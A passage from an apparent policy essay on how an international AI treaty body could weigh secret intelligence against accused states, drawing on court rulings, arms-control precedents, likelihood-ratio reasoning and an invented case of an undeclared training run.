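The court held that Kadi was entitled to know the reasons and that at least one of them needed adequate factual support. If security prevented the EU from showing Kadi the evidence, the EU could show it to the judges, who might order a summary or give the evidence less weight. If the EU would not or could not do that either, the judges would decide on the disclosed material alone. The court found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, but he had denied them and the EU had produced nothing to support them,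 so the EU lost. The UN had taken Kadi off its list the previous October.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has been more generous to accusers. Its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 concerned two British destroyers that hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, killing 44 people. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court said that a state harmed in another state's territory often cannot get direct proof, because the other state controls the area. The injured state may therefore rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, nor did it shift the burden of proof.

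Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts found that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, held it responsible for failing to warn the ships, and later ordered it to pay about £844,000.

Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. The court declared that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but still relied on the recovered mines as evidence. A council could similarly condemn a computer intrusion and still consider the training logs that the intruder copied.

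### How far the rules carry over to states

Lubanga and the British detainees risked their liberty, which an accused state does not. The human rights treaties behind the European rulings protect people and private organisations from governments. None of these cases gives an accused government a right to see another government's intelligence.

An accused state is also better able to answer than a detainee, because it controls the site, the staff and most of the records, and has its own intelligence service. It can do more harm with what it learns, because it can arrest the informant. These differences justify showing a state less than a court would show a person. *Corfu Channel* supports drawing inferences when the state holds the records and will not produce them.

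Courts require disclosure partly because it makes mistakes easier to catch, and this applies equally to states. The Iraqi diplomat questioned about the Niger letters pointed inspectors to a flaw in their form that the inspectors might not have thought to check. Engineers at an accused laboratory might notice that a supposed log lists a server they had scrapped a year earlier.

The rules for persons would apply directly if a finding led to sanctions on a named company or official. If the EU froze an AI laboratory's European assets, the laboratory could sue in the EU's courts. Those courts would ask for evidence, and under the Kadi judgment the EU would lose if the AI body could give the EU only a summary of reasons. So even a body with no duty to show the accused state its evidence would need some that it could pass on to the EU.

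### Four procedures for an AI body

The four procedures below can be combined. They differ most in what happens when the supplying state refuses to cooperate.

| Procedure | What the accused state gets | If the supplying state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser argues its case before the council | The accuser's name and whatever it presents | No case, unless another state brings one |
| Minimum summary | The allegation, in enough detail to answer | The intelligence can serve only as a lead |
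| Cleared defender | Somebody who can attack the secret evidence | The council may not consider what the defender has not seen |
| No finding on undisclosed material alone | A guarantee that secrets cannot decide the case | The finding needs other evidence, or a breach such as refusing inspectors |

### Making the accuser argue

Rauf and Kelley proposed the first procedure for the IAEA, in a passage that Arms Control Law reproduces. A state making an allegation would give its information to the Director General, who would share it with the Board. The Board would hear the accuser and the accused, then decide what to do, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote. Rauf and Kelley took the idea from the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and pointed to a similar procedure for disputes in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran had recommended the chemical weapons model to the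 Board in March 2013, because under that model the accusing state takes responsibility for a false charge.

The agency could only pass on questions about the alleged studies, but the proposal would have forced the United States to answer them. It would also discourage careless accusations, since a charge that proved false would hurt the accuser's reputation. Governments may not use such a procedure, however. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. Members had suspicions but preferred to raise them in private.

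A debate between governments is also a poor way to establish technical facts. Yousry Abushady, a former head of an IAEA safeguards section, supported open discussion at the Board in a comment on Jenkins's article, citing the "false accusation" that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The accusation was true, and an open debate in 2011 would have let Syria's defenders argue at length that it was false.

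Both treaties make the accuser come forward before the inspection, when a false report does the least harm. An AI body's secretariat could instead accept a tip in confidence and send inspectors. If they returned without proof and the state that supplied the tip still wanted a finding, that state would have to argue its case before the council, where the accused state could question it.

### The minimum summary

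A fair summary must let an innocent state prove its innocence. A practical test, from *A and Others*, is whether the allegation is specific enough to contradict. "The state hosted an undeclared training run in 2026" fails this test, because the state would have to account for every computer in the country for a year. A summary that names the site, the period and the approximate size of the run might pass.

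How precisely the summary must date an alleged run depends on the agreement's limit. Suppose the summary alleges a forbidden run at a 100 MW site full of GB300 chips during a 90-day period. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, the state can immediately answer that the site could not have reached it in that time, provided inspectors confirm the number and type of chips. If the limit is 10²⁴, a forbidden run would take a little over three hours, and 90 days contain more than 600 stretches of that length. The state would have to account for nearly all of them unless the summary gave the date.

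Giving the date may expose the source. It could, for example, narrow the suspects from 400 people who worked at the site during those months to 30 who were on shift that night. A low limit therefore makes it much harder to give the accused state the detail it needs while preserving the secrecy the supplying state needs.

The secretariat can reduce the conflict by obtaining the site's logs, power data and staff rosters for all 90 days before it gives the accused state the summary. A guilty state could not then write logs to fit the allegation. If the records accounted for the night in question, the secretariat could drop the matter without disclosing the date. Otherwise it would need to disclose the date, but it would also have the gap in the records as evidence.

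### The cleared defender

No supplying state would let a lawyer from the accused government read its intercepts. But the accused state could choose a defender from a list of experts from uninvolved countries, agreed before any dispute arose. The defender would look for weaknesses in the accusation, while the cleared examiner described earlier reports to the council on whether the material supports the claim.

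To avoid the British advocates' difficulty, the defender could take instructions before seeing anything secret. The accused state would explain what each of its large sites had been doing, how it wrote its logs and who held which jobs. Afterwards the defender could put questions to the state through the secretariat, mixed with others to hide which ones mattered. For example, a question about one cooling pump could be part of a request for a year of maintenance records.

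The accused state would have to trust a foreigner with industrial and perhaps military secrets, and some states would refuse. Independent experts on AI training would also be scarce. Even with a good defender, the accused state would still need the summary. In *A and Others*, every detainee had special advocates, and four of the detainees still won.

### No finding on undisclosed material alone

Under a rule like the European court's, the council could not base a finding solely or decisively on material the accused state had not seen at least in summary. One objection is that a noncompliant state would sometimes avoid a finding.

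The rule would have changed little in the nuclear cases, since the findings against North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 rested on a failure to cooperate. American intelligence was important to the 2011 finding on Syria, but the United States had published its photographs of the reactor in April 2008, so Syria could answer them.

Requiring the supplying state to show the accused state enough to answer would prevent more findings in AI cases, because a state can delete its logs and then let the inspectors in. Making deletion a breach helps only if the council knows that the logs existed, and at an undeclared site it might not. The supplying state would then have to choose between disclosing enough of its evidence and giving up the finding. Some would protect the source, as Britain did with the control orders. They could still act on the intelligence themselves, through export controls or sanctions,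 but not in the name of the international body.

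## Weighing intelligence supplied by rival AI powers

A fair summary of the intelligence lets the accused state answer an accusation, but delegates must still decide how much to believe the accuser. Under an AI agreement, the accusation would often come from the United States against China, or the reverse, because few other states have the satellites, hackers and informants to watch the leading laboratories in either country.

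The United States and China would each also gain from a finding against the other. If a council found China in noncompliance, Washington could more easily persuade other governments to stop selling it chips, and American AI companies would have a weaker competitor. A finding against the United States might stop an American laboratory's work while Chinese ones caught up. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments discussed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026 amid accusations of AI theft. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on a coalition that these two states would lead, and it makes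 verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

A supplying state can mislead a council without forging anything, simply by choosing what to share. Suppose an American agency watches 100 Chinese data centres, one of which has hosted a forbidden training run. Its methods flag a guilty site 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag 2 per cent of innocent ones. On average it will flag 0.8 guilty sites and 1.98 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is:

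0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1.98) ≈ 29%

A council that receives an intelligence agency's file on one flagged site will see only suspicious material, all of it genuine, and may think guilt far more likely than it is. To judge the file, the council needs to know how many sites the agency examined and how often its methods go wrong. The agency will be reluctant to give either number, because both reveal how much it can detect.

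### UNSCOM and Blix's rule

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, and governments lent it most of its inspectors. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, flown by American pilots.

Some of this help was excellent. Israel, an enemy that Iraq had hit with missiles during the war, gave UNSCOM papers on Iraqi purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. The inspectors confirmed the purchases through the suppliers, which had no quarrel with Iraq, and found that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents.

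From 1996 inspectors also used radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security units that were hiding material from them. This served UNSCOM's own task, though UNSCOM needed foreign governments to interpret the recordings. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American engineers had hidden antennas in the relay equipment for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and that these picked up Iraqi military communications. The United States had not told UNSCOM about them.

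Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and the complaint now looked partly true. By then UNSCOM's staff had already left, withdrawing in December 1998 just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections. UN inspectors did not return for almost four years.

Hans Blix, who had headed the IAEA until 1997, ran the body that replaced UNSCOM. Its inspectors were UN employees, and Blix insisted that governments could give them intelligence but would get none in return. After the 2003 invasion, Blix told the BBC that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites governments had suggested, and that none of it involved weapons of mass destruction. Because the inspectors owed nothing to the governments that supplied intelligence, they could report this freely. But they could not stop governments from relying on their own intelligence instead,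 such as the material Powell had presented to the Security Council in February 2003.

The rule cannot be complete, since a supplying state can often see where inspectors go and read what they publish. It would also be harder to keep in a data centre than in Iraq. A device that measures the traffic between chips could, with a small change, copy parts of the model. Even unaltered devices reveal more than intended. Daley warns that a series of narrow reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring records. Future AI systems may extract still more from the same stored data. An AI body would therefore need to let the host examine every device before installation, and to delete raw readings after a fixed time.

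### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile that the treaty banned. It did not publish the missile's name, the test dates or any evidence. Russia said for years that it did not know which missile the Americans meant, although the United States said it had privately given Russia enough detail to identify it.

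An American official named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017. A year later Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the reasoning. The treaty let a party test a sea-based missile from a fixed launcher on land, even to long range. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test might have looked legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

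The explanation reveals little about any satellite or informant, yet makes clear what Russia would have to disprove. If the United States had published it in 2014, its allies might have acted sooner. In July 2018, NATO still called a violation only the "most plausible" assessment. In November, the Dutch government told parliament that its own intelligence confirmed the missile's development. On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers jointly concluded that Russia had broken the treaty, nearly four and a half years after the first accusation.

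The United States eventually persuaded all its allies but few other governments. That month the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution supporting the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. The resolution did not address who had violated the treaty, but the abstentions suggest that many governments preferred not to take a side. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container in Moscow and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. Visitors could not verify the range from the container, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty that August.

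A council of 35 or 50 states would contain many of the governments that abstained. An AI dispute would also leave less time, since four and a half years is longer than most AI models stay in use.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

In 2026 the United States made an accusation that an international body could compare with its own measurements. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The American delegation had the speech circulated as an official conference document (DiNanno 2026). DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that the surrounding rock shakes less.

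The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors. The organisation's head replied the same day. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) said that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more and had found no event on the date in question "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". Within days, China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in China's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

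On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he said had come from Lop Nur, China's test site. In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and that the data alone could not show their cause with confidence.

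Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned these events only in the second statement, and suggests that the Americans may have been in touch with the organisation between the two statements. The first statement was easy to misread. If China had muffled a 200-tonne explosion by a factor of 20, the signal would have looked like that of a 10-tonne explosion, a fiftieth of the size the network can reliably identify. The lack of a detection was therefore no evidence against a Chinese test, and the weak signal was only slight evidence for one.

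Several outside analysts examined what was public.

| Who | What they used | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation | Seismic records, with one good station | Could not confirm or refute a test |
| Rodgers and Bermudez, of the US think tank CSIS | Commercial images of one tunnel area, 26 March and 25 June 2020 | No significant change |
| SWP, a German research institute | Published seismic data and other reports | Inconclusive, but to be taken seriously |

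NORSAR found that the signal's compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that small earthquakes can look the same, particularly from a single station. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) adds that China might have used another part of the site or left no traces visible to satellites.

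SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) makes the best case for the accusation. It argues that the first event was the explosion and the second the collapse of the cavity. Floyd's coordinates are hard to reconcile with this because they put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and a cavity collapses at the site of the explosion. Osugi places both events more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The coordinates may be wrong by that much, because locations from so few stations are poor, but then they also cannot show that the events happened under the test site.

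Decoupling also makes the accusation hard to disprove, because it explains why the evidence is weak. The argument has a long political history. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide explosions this way, and chose the assumptions about geology and construction that made cheating look easiest. The physics was sound in both disputes, but an accuser who attributes every missing signal to concealment should have to say what evidence would count against the charge.

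The United States also had an interest in making the allegation. In October 2025 Trump had announced that the country would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before accusing China. China called the charge a pretext. But the motive is not simple, because SWP argues that the United States would lose most if everyone resumed testing, having already learned the most from its 1,054 tests.

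Yeaw declined to tell a reporter whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). On 23 February he gave the Geneva conference what he called new, declassified details (Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). These again included the recording from Kazakhstan, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament centre in Vienna. The same day, another American official accused DeepSeek of using banned chips and would not explain how the government knew. Outsiders could at least examine a recording in the nuclear case. No other government had confirmed the test as of 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

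If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for clarification or requested an inspection. Osugi notes that the member states, not Floyd's staff, would still have made the final judgement on what the event was.

An AI body could avoid the confusion of February 2026 by publishing its detection limits before any dispute, including the largest computing run that errors in its power accounting could hide. Neither rival could then claim that a failure to detect a violation proved more than it did.

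### The panel on North Korea

In 2009 the Security Council created a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. Its eight members came from countries that included the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, so experts from rival powers together examined evidence that governments supplied. Over fifteen years the panel published long reports, with photographs and shipping records that outsiders could check.

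The panel's members were never independent of their governments. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described Russian breaches. The United States then blocked publication of the altered version.

The panel ended when one of the powers it depended on became a suspect. By early 2024 it was looking into reports that North Korea was sending Russia weapons for the war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with thirteen of the Council's fifteen members in favor and China abstaining. In the panel's last days, its monitors reported that missile debris from the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

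In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. No veto can stop it, and its first report, in May 2025, covered the military cooperation between North Korea and Russia that had led to the end of the old panel. But the other ten members are American allies or close partners. The team can publish good evidence, but it cannot offer conclusions that a Chinese and a Russian expert have also signed, as the old panel sometimes could.

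The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council. If a panel on AI needed the Council to renew it each year, either country could end the panel by vetoing its renewal if it strongly objected to the panel's work.

### The dispute over accepting intelligence

Acton argues that intelligence agencies and inspectorates complement each other, since agencies can find hidden work and inspectorates have the standing to go in and check. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence carries risks for both sides but wants it to become more common and less controversial.

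The growth medium in Iraq and the uranium at Turquzabad support this view, as does the failure in Syria, where the United States told the IAEA about the reactor only after Israel had bombed it. A biased supplier does little harm under this arrangement, because a bad tip subjects an innocent state to an inspection at most.

Sceptics reply that a state can gain control of the body even by supplying true tips, because whoever supplies them decides whom the body investigates. If American intelligence provides most of the leads, the inspectors will mostly visit America's adversaries. Every finding could be correct and the overall record still unfair, because the inspectors would not have looked as hard at America's friends. Maslov and Ustinov ask whether such work could turn the IAEA into "a tool for verifying intelligence data".

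A state that supplies intelligence can also press the inspecting agency to act on it. In September 2018 Netanyahu complained to the UN General Assembly that the IAEA had not inspected a single new site from the Iranian archive Israel had given it. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, replied that it took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when needed. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad five months later. The timing may reflect careful checking or pressure, and outsiders cannot tell which.

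Sceptics can also point to South Korea. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA Board made no finding of noncompliance. The quantities were very small and South Korea had come forward itself, but a state without American protection might not have been treated so gently.

That complaint concerns the Board more than the inspectors, and Alvira warns in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that confusing the two damages the agency. Alvira adds that states have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance, so people can mistake a finding for proof of a secret weapons programme. That mistake matters most when the state that supplied the intelligence wants grounds for an attack. Israel, which had stolen the archive that guided the inspectors, struck Iran a day after the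 Board's vote in June 2025.

Acton has the stronger argument on whether to accept intelligence, because a body that refused it would miss most hidden sites. But the sceptics are right that authenticating each document does not correct a bias in who gets investigated. The most direct remedy is to inspect a fixed number of randomly chosen data centres in both countries every year, regardless of any tips. If random visits found undeclared runs about as often in the United States as in China, while nearly all the tips concerned China, the council would have evidence that the tips reflected this bias rather than a difference in compliance.

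### Confirmation from a state outside both alliances

An accusation is stronger evidence for a council if the accuser has nothing to gain from making it. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China broke the agreement. If China did, the United States would accuse it 90 per cent of the time. If China did not, but the evidence was ambiguous, the United States might still accuse it 45 per cent of the time. The accusation therefore doubles the odds of a breach, raising the probability to only 33 per cent. A state with no stake might accuse China 50 per cent of the time if it had broken the agreement, but only 5 per cent of the time if it had not. That state's accusation multiplies the odds by ten, raising the probability to 71 per cent.

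Few states are both neutral and able to check such intelligence themselves. India has satellites and a large intelligence service, but it also has a border dispute with China. Smaller neutral states cannot see inside a foreign data centre and may depend on a great power for what they know. A neutral government could therefore be repeating an American briefing, much as the French assessment on Niger's uranium appeared independent but rested on the same forged letters.

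Third countries are more useful when their own records cover part of the case. The chips DeepSeek allegedly used had reportedly passed through data centres in other countries before being dismantled and shipped to China. Customs officers, landlords and power companies there could confirm the shipment without spying. The host government might be embarrassed by its own part in the affair, which would make its confirmation more credible.

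An ally's refusal to confirm a claim can also carry weight. Norway belongs to NATO, so its endorsement of the American claim about Lop Nur would have persuaded few sceptics. But Norwegian specialists said they could neither confirm nor refute the claim, and sceptics had little reason to suspect them of favouring China.

### The same rules for every supplier

A council could require every supplying state, friendly or not, to answer the same questions about where its intelligence came from, what doubts its own analysts had, and how many sites it had examined and cleared. The secretariat could also record how each state's earlier tips had turned out. If UNSCOM's successor had kept such a record, delegates would have learned a good deal from seeing three useful sites and no weapons. The IAEA gave no such count when it described its rules in 2014.

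The record should stay with the council. If the secretariat published it, a state could learn which of its reports the inspectors had confirmed, which is feedback that Blix's rule is meant to prevent. A supplier that sits on the council could learn the same thing from a confidential record, so the record should combine results over several years and leave out individual sites.

States might also set standards of proof more carefully if the same standards applied to them. If the council accepts power data and one intercepted call as enough to demand access to a site in Inner Mongolia, it would accept the same evidence against a site in Texas. Washington and Beijing would each have to decide whether they wanted that standard before knowing which of them would be accused first.

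Holding every state to the same rules ensures that the council can compare their files, but some files will still contain more evidence than others. The United States can photograph and intercept far more than Chile can, and its file will be thicker for that reason alone. China may also learn about American laboratories more easily, from the press, court cases and departing employees, than the United States can learn about Chinese ones.

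### Panels that both rivals accept

Daley proposes a "jointly trusted panel" for the related task of testing how easily a state could evade the monitoring system. The parties would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test for and disclose who paid for the work. Independent groups would repeat the tests. The panel would keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Daley adds that none of this creates shared assurance if the parties distrust the panel.

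The same kind of panel could judge supplied intelligence, with changes that the North Korean case suggests. Its mandate should continue unless a vote ends it. Its members should be employees of the body. They should decide by majority and publish dissents, because a consensus rule lets one government's expert block a report.

Choosing the panel's members is the hardest part. The two rivals could start from a list of 30 experts, drawn up before any dispute, and each strike out up to 8. The secretariat would then draw 7 by lot from the 14 or more names left, so neither rival could pack the panel. Both would still have grounds for complaint, because many of the people who understand large training runs have worked for American or Chinese companies or hope to.

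A panel that includes American and Chinese nationals would know more than a panel of outsiders, and a unanimous report from it would be very persuasive. But each rival's expert would see the other's intelligence, so the supplying state would probably hold back its best material. A panel of outsiders would see more intelligence but have less authority with the side it ruled against. The outsiders seem the better choice for judging secret files, and the mixed panel should work on methods and on evidence that both sides can already see.

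### The body's own satellites and analysts

An international body that collects its own evidence depends less on the motives of the states that supply intelligence. In May 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at a UN session on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union then had a near-monopoly on good satellite images. A UN group of experts reported in 1981 that the idea was feasible, and that the agency could begin by interpreting other states' images, then build its own ground stations, and finally launch its own satellites. Neither superpower supported the agency, and the UN never created it.

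France wanted an international body to launch its own satellites, but such a body can now buy commercial images, as the IAEA routinely does. These images are not fully independent, because governments license the companies that sell them. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplied commercial satellite images. An international AI body should therefore have contracts with companies in several countries, including the United States and China. If American and Chinese satellites photographed the same data centre in the same week, comparing the images would expose a doctored one.

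Images do not show what chips compute, so analysts are a better investment than imagery. A secretariat with twenty people who can read training logs, rerun calculations and recognise an outdated chip inventory could test a supplied document without asking another government what it means.

The test ban organisation shows both the value of independent sensors and their dependence on members' funding. Its network has 307 certified stations out of a planned 337 and produced the readings from Kazakhstan that the United States cited, so Norwegian, German and Japanese analysts could argue about the same event. But a rival that cannot corrupt such a body's data may still be able to withhold funding, and in August 2026 SWP reported that the American contribution for the year was still outstanding.

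### Methods that both rivals have tested

In the 1980s the US Senate had still not approved a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as mired in arguments over Soviet cheating. Part of the disagreement was about geology. The Americans had worked out their formulas in Nevada, but the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better. A Soviet explosion of 150 kilotons registered about 0.4 magnitude units higher than a Nevada explosion of the same size. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, so without a correction the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields by a factor of about:

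10^(0.4 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 3.2

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. They agreed on new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Better relations between the two governments explain much of this progress, but the experiment also gave them measurements that neither could dismiss as the other's invention. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for AI.

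American analysts estimating a Chinese training run from its power use could make a similar mistake. By the earlier estimates, 90 days at a 100 MW site would stay under a limit of 4×10²⁶ operations with H100-class chips but exceed it with GB300s, so an assumption about the chips would decide whether the site came under suspicion. To avoid such disputes, each country could run a training job of undisclosed size, let the other's engineers estimate the size from agreed sensors, and then reveal it. The errors would show how much weight such estimates deserve.

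*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum with Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It proposes turning the goals of an agreement into concrete, checkable claims, and groups the methods for checking them into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It stresses that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, with government and industry involved.

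Proof-based methods suit rivals particularly well. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case from the Chinese side. Its suggestions include tamper-evident records of what a model did and tests that third parties can repeat. But the accused state has to take part. Such a proof can show that a declared run stayed within the limit, but it can't reveal a run on chips the state never declared.

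A shared facility could help check documents as well as declarations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides have verified and can trust. If a state supplied stolen checkpoints from a forbidden run, the secretariat could repeat part of the training there. Neither rival would have to accept a result from the other's computers, though both would have to accept that the centre's chips had not been tampered with.

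The United States and China have said and done enough to make joint testing conceivable, but not likely soon. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports research on verifying nuclear disarmament, including new technologies and exchanges between experts. Yet SWP reports that China and Russia declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). If American officials use the results to strengthen the charge about Lop Nur, China could object that the United States calibrated its detection methods alone.

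Joint tests cannot measure how reliable an informant or an intercepted call is, so the council would still have to judge that by other means. But the tests could reduce what an informant has to prove. If both rivals accept that a certain pattern of power use and network traffic indicates training, the informant only has to tell inspectors where to look for it.

Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban treaty's monitoring system, much of it before governments were ready to agree on a ban. Two decades is too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones, which the two governments could begin without trusting each other.

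## A worked case: an alleged undeclared training run

The case below is invented, including the states, the site and every probability. It follows one accusation from the first tip to the written finding.

This case uses Daley's agreement, with the threshold for declaring a training run set at 10²⁶ operations. An agreement between two states has no third party to judge an accusation, so this one has a 35-member council, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes on the case. The deadlines come from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council calls for a challenge inspection.

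The invented agreement leaves out two of that draft's rules. The draft requires the council to approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so an accused state with a seat could block the inspection. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If either were accused, its officials could read the accuser's file before the inspectors arrived.

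### The accusation

State C runs a 100 MW data centre filled with Nvidia's GB300 chips. C has declared that the site answers customers' requests at about half capacity. In May, C's main rival, State A, confidentially gives the secretariat commercial satellite images and an internal document. The infrared images show the whole cooling plant working day and night through March and early April. The document looks like a progress report from C's national laboratory. It describes a training run of 3×10²⁶ operations that began at the site on 1 March and took 41 days, which agrees with the earlier capacity calculation. C never declared such a run. A refuses to explain how it got the document.

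Two days later A's ally, State B, reports the same run and says that it has its own source.

Under the MIRI draft, A could raise its concern with C, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, but C could use those days to delete its logs. The draft also lets the council call for an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis, so the secretariat asks for one before it questions C. During the 24 hours before access, officials may watch the site and inspect vehicles that leave it. They might stop a van carrying drives, but C could still send the model out over a cable in minutes.

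### Multiplying the odds

The calculation starts with how likely a breach was before anyone accused C. Suppose the secretariat thinks one in 20 sites like this one hides a forbidden run. The probability is then 5 per cent, and the odds are 1 to 19. For each new item of evidence, the secretariat estimates how probable the item would be if C had hidden a run, and how probable it would be if C had not. It divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiplies the old odds by that ratio to get the new odds.

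| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a hidden run | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Images | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Images and document | 6 for the document | 24 to 19 | 56% |
| The same, if forgery is three times as probable | 2 for the document | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| Images, document and B's report, if B's source is independent | 5 for B's report | 120 to 19 | 86% |
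| The same, if B repeats A's source | 1 for B's report | 24 to 19 | 56% |
| Images, document and inspection, with B adding nothing | 20 for the inspection | 480 to 19 | 96% |

If C had hidden a training run, there would be perhaps an 80 per cent chance of seeing images like these. But perhaps 20 per cent of innocent sites would look the same, because demand had risen or engineers were testing the equipment. The images are therefore four times as likely if C hid a run as if it did not. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend, because images do not show what the chips compute.

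If C had trained the model, A might have obtained a document like this 30 per cent of the time. If C had not, the document must be forged, altered or misleading, and A might still have supplied one 5 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of six. The 5 per cent estimate has to take the images into account, because a forger would choose a site that already looked suspicious. A delegate who thinks forgery three times as probable would use 15 per cent instead, which cuts the ratio to two and the probability that C trained the model to 30 per cent. Two delegates who disagree only about the risk of forgery can therefore disagree about whether C probably trained the model.

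B's report would raise the probability that the run happened from 56 to 86 per cent if B had a separate source. But the secretariat notices that B has misspelled an engineer's name exactly as A's document does, which suggests that the two reports have a common origin. If B only read A's file, its report was equally probable whether or not the run happened, so the likelihood ratio is one and the probability stays at 56 per cent.

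B's report could also fall between these extremes. If B's officers had separately questioned the informant who gave A the document, they might have corrected A's misunderstandings but not the informant's lies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports such overlapping reports count as. In their model, where each report is right 65 per cent of the time, three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and one if they are copies. In the invented case, a ratio of two for B's report would give a probability of 72 per cent.

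The same study shows a risk for any secretariat that uses AI to combine reports. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source only once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 trials, and their answers moved further from the correct probability.

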